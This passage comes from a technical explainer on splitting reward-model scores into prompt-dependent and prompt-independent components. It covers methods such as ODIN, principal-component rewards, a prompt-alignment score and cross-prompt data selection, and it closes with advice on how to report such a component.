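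These results are good evidence that the training method works, but much weaker evidence about v itself, because RewardBench and AlpacaEval test the total reward. A rule for selecting training data can be useful even if it doesn't measure a bias correctly.

Mao and colleagues mention a simpler rule but report no results for it. A developer could select comparisons with a small total gap, which are those the model currently gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin. This omission is important because their rule and the simpler one choose nearly the same data if the original prompt has most of the weight. Testing selection by the mean gap, or by length in the length-biased dataset, would also have shown how much the logistic centre contributes. They varied the clustering method and the smoothing of the threshold, which left the SHP average between 0.70 and 0.72, but they did not vary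 the rule for v or the prompt weights.

#### When the reward is a product

Mao and colleagues also asked whether selection could work when the reward is not a sum. For the reward, they used the product of length and suitability described earlier, with prompts and responses from SHP and random noise added to the suitability factor. They then calculated v as if the reward were additive.

Most pairs with a shorter winner got a lower v than pairs with a longer winner. Selection would therefore tend to favor pairs that counteract the length preference. The evidence is a plot of calculated values, and the simulation did not include training a reward model, so the benefit for training is an inference. Still, the simulation supports the claim that v can put pairs in a useful order even when there is no additive component for it to measure.

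### Discarding v to keep a "clean" reward

If v is a bias, it seems natural to subtract it and train a language model on the remaining reward. This use depends most on the offset. Suppose three responses to one prompt have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Here are two possible splits.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| r1 when r2 = (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
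| r1 when r2 = (3, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both splits have the same total rewards, so they fit every label equally well. But if the developer discards r2, the remaining reward is higher for the first response under one split and higher for the second response under the other.

The language model would change accordingly. Suppose the reference model gives all three responses the same probability and the penalty strength β is 1. Under the standard RLHF objective, the total reward leads to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while the reward (−1, 1, 0) leads to 9%, 67% and 24%. In general, discarding v multiplies the odds of a over b by e^(−v/β), so the choice of split matters more when β is smaller.

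Choosing a different split can change any ranking. A developer who wanted the third response to rank highest could choose r2 = (2, 1, −1), which leaves (0, 0, 1) as the other component. With the logistic centre, there may be no reward to train on, because the pair-level terms can fail the cycle condition.

A convention would make the split unique but not necessarily good. Suppose response a is accurate, response b contains a factual error, and a's reward is 2 higher than b's under every prompt. The mean, median and logistic centre all give v = 2 and u = 0, so the supposedly clean reward u doesn't favour the accurate answer over the false one. A preference that doesn't change with the prompt may be a bias, but it may also be a preference for truth, clear writing or safe advice.

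Mao and colleagues warn against this use, writing that inaccuracy in their split "prevents us from directly using the prompt-related reward as the score". Their reason is that real rewards may not be additive. Their reward models score responses with the total reward. The offset is another reason to avoid this use, and it would remain even if a reward were exactly additive.

### Components that come from an added constraint or measurement

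Other methods obtain components without a logistic centre. Each has to add something that the preference labels don't supply.

#### A quality score unrelated to length

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training encourages the length output to correlate with response length and the quality output not to. The developer then discards the length output and trains the language model on the quality output.

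In a simple version of the constraint, the length output must be a fixed amount per word, and the quality score must be uncorrelated with length. Suppose three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words and total rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The length output must then be 0.5 per 100 words, which leaves quality scores of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. This split comes from the assumption that quality is uncorrelated with length, not from the labels. That assumption is close to the one Xu and colleagues built into their prior for elaborate answers. If the 300-word response really is better than the 100-word one, the method has removed a real difference. ODIN is also limited to length, which is why *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* leaves it out of its experiments.

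Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply a similar constraint to several named features at once, such as length and an agreeable tone. They penalise correlation between the total reward and each feature within a training batch, without splitting the reward. The penalty is meant to change the total reward, so it isn't another split of the same reward gaps.

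However, the correlation is calculated across prompts, so it depends on the prompt-level shift f(x). Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words, another has responses of 300 and 400 words, and under each prompt the shorter response gets a reward of 0 and the longer one gets 1. The correlation between reward and length is 0.45. Subtracting 0.5 from both rewards under the second prompt reduces it to zero, although the longer response still wins by 1 under both prompts. This part of the penalty could therefore disappear without any change in the model's preferences. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before calculating the correlation would prevent this. Ye and colleagues also use a second term, unaffected by the shift, that encourages a larger reward gap when the two responses have similar shortcut features.

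#### Principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for many reward components at once. A network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen response's features. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction defines a reward, a weighted sum of the features, so a network with 2,048 features gives 2,048 rewards.

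Requiring the principal components to be perpendicular and ordered by variance determines them up to sign, provided that no two have equal variance. Both conditions depend on how the network represents responses. Suppose the differences in two features each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The first component then weights the features equally. If we double the first feature, its weight becomes about 6.6 times the other's, measured in the original units. A network could double a feature and halve its weight in the final reward without changing any total reward. Two reward models with identical preferences can therefore have different principal components.

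The components are still useful for adapting to a new user. Luo and colleagues weighted each of the first 100 components by how well it predicted five example comparisons for a given attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour. With Gemma-2B-RM, a small reward model, average accuracy on the attributes rose from 71.4% for a single reward to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement came from having many directions and a few labels to weight them, not from finding the right components. With a larger Llama-based model, one type of random direction raised accuracy and the other slightly lowered it, while principal components did better than both.

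Labels such as "the humour component" need more support. For Gemma-2B-RM, one direction predicted 96.4% of the humour comparisons, but it was the best of 100 directions on those same comparisons. Luo and colleagues did not examine each direction by hand, and they note that their method does not control what a direction means. The components are also not estimates of u and v, because each can depend on both the prompt and the response.

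#### A separate score for fit with the prompt

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* computes a prompt-alignment score before training the reward model. A separate network reads features of a response and predicts an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The score, s(x,y), is the squared prediction error, so a low score means that the response reveals a lot about the question or task in its prompt.

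The network learned from 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt are expected to share its intention but differ in incidental features such as length and flattery, which should average out. On 300 test pairs, the score was higher for the original response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It was higher for the human-chosen response than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, so it cannot replace preference labels.

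Reward training adds k[s(x,y_c) − s(x,y_r)] to the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss. As shown earlier, a flexible network then learns the ordinary reward minus k × s. The developer uses this learned reward without adding k × s back, so a response with a low prediction error gets a bonus. The subtraction is well defined because s is defined and measured separately. The labels still don't determine k, since any value can fit them equally well in this ideal case. The published results use the value of k that performed best.

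The score isn't an estimate of u either. If p(y) is the prompt embedding predicted from response y, and e(x) is the actual embedding, the difference in score between a and b is

|p(a)|² − |p(b)|² − 2e(x)·(p(a) − p(b)).

The first two terms are the same under every prompt, so even a score designed to measure fit with the prompt has a pair-level term.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, the method raised overall RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. In the rewriting test described above, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the shorter version higher rose from 24.6% to 48.0%, close to an even split. The share of cases in which it scored an on-topic response above a longer one that drifted off topic rose from 50.0% to 64.2%.

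Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and from 83.2% to 79.1% in a smaller model. A refusal of a harmful request can look off topic, so a score that rewards fit with the prompt can favour the harmful answer. The researchers turn the score off when the chosen response fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, but this only partly solves the problem. The score can also favour a relevant answer that is false. Even after measuring a component, the developer still has to decide whether more of it is better.

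| Method | What fixes the components | What the developer still has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic centre | The average of sigmoid(u) over prompts equals one half for each pair | The rule and the prompt weights |
| ODIN | A length output, and a quality output that does not correlate with length | That quality is unrelated to length |
| Principal components | Right angles and the order of variance | The choice and scale of features, the signs, and the meaning of each component |
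| Prompt-alignment score | A separate network's error in predicting the prompt | The size of the bonus, and whether fit with the prompt is desirable |

### Comparing scores across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of responses across thousands of prompts. The prompt-level shift f(x) can then change which responses are kept, even though it changes no comparison within a prompt. In the sky example from the first section, a developer who keeps the top two of the four responses would keep one from each prompt under the original rewards, but two from the child's prompt under the shifted rewards.

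*Poolwise* tests this kind of selection. It ranks a pool of responses by reward, keeps a fixed fraction and reports the average human rating of those responses. It reports accuracy within prompts separately. The main pool has 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each, and the test keeps 454 of the 1,512 responses. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 4. Six released reward models reached 3.20 to 3.33, while selecting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73.

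To locate the shortfall, *Poolwise* keeps each reward model's ranking within every prompt but chooses the best number of responses to take from each prompt. This would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055, so about nine-tenths of the shortfall came from how the reward models compared prompts. These gains are calculated from single human ratings, which are noisy, so a better reward model might not achieve them.

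Subtracting the average reward of reference responses to the same prompt lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models. The drop equals the fraction of selected responses that were replaced, multiplied by the difference in average rating between the removed responses and their replacements. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the drop was 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 points.

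Subtracting a prompt's average reward is a mistake for the same reason that discarding v is. A part of the reward can be useful even if the training labels did not determine it. Also, no set of reference responses isolates a pure prompt effect, and the result changed somewhat depending on which language model wrote the references.

The same subtraction that lowered helpfulness ratings also reduced the share of selected responses that followed their instructions exactly, by 6 to 11 percentage points across the six models. For news summaries, it reduced coverage of important content for five of the six models, although one of those reductions was too small to distinguish from zero.

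A second *Poolwise* training experiment, on HelpSteer2 data, found that accuracy within prompts also doesn't reveal this problem in models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Their accuracy within prompts was 66.8%, close to the 68.1% of models trained to match human ratings. But the responses they selected had an average rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22 for the models trained on ratings. That difference is nearly half of the ratings-trained models' improvement over random selection.

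A fixed cut-off can also fail on new data. Thresholds that kept 30% of responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Developers who filter data this way should check their scores against ratings from the new dataset.

It is less clear how much a language model trained on the data benefits from better selection. In a preliminary test, *Poolwise* compared language models trained on data selected with the original scores with models trained on data selected with the centred scores. Judges found no difference between the two, and neither was clearly better than the model before training. The judges were also inconsistent when the two answers swapped order, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

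### What to report with a component

A reader can interpret a reward component only with enough information to reproduce it and test the claim attached to it. A useful report includes four things:

1. The convention. Give the rule that selects the split, such as a zero mean or the logistic centre, and state whether the component comes from scores for single responses. If the component comes from a separate measurement, describe the measurement and how its weight was chosen.
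2. The prompt distribution. List the prompts or explain how they were sampled, and give their weights, including any extra weight on the original prompt. State which gaps come from human labels and which are the network's extrapolations.
3. Stability under other conventions. Recalculate the component with at least one other rule and another reasonable set of prompt weights. If the component selects data, report how much of the selection changes. If scores cross prompts, also test the effect of changing the prompt levels.
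4. An intervention. Change the feature that the component supposedly measures, keep the rest of the response as similar as possible, and report the change in the total reward under several prompts.

For the vaccine pair, such a report would give the logistic centre of 1 for equal prompt weights, along with the earlier values of 2.59 and −0.59 for other weights. The intervention would lengthen the two-sentence explanation without adding information. If the reward rose under all three prompts, including the request for a summary, that would be evidence that the model rewards length itself. If it rose only under the request for detail, the model might just be following the prompt.
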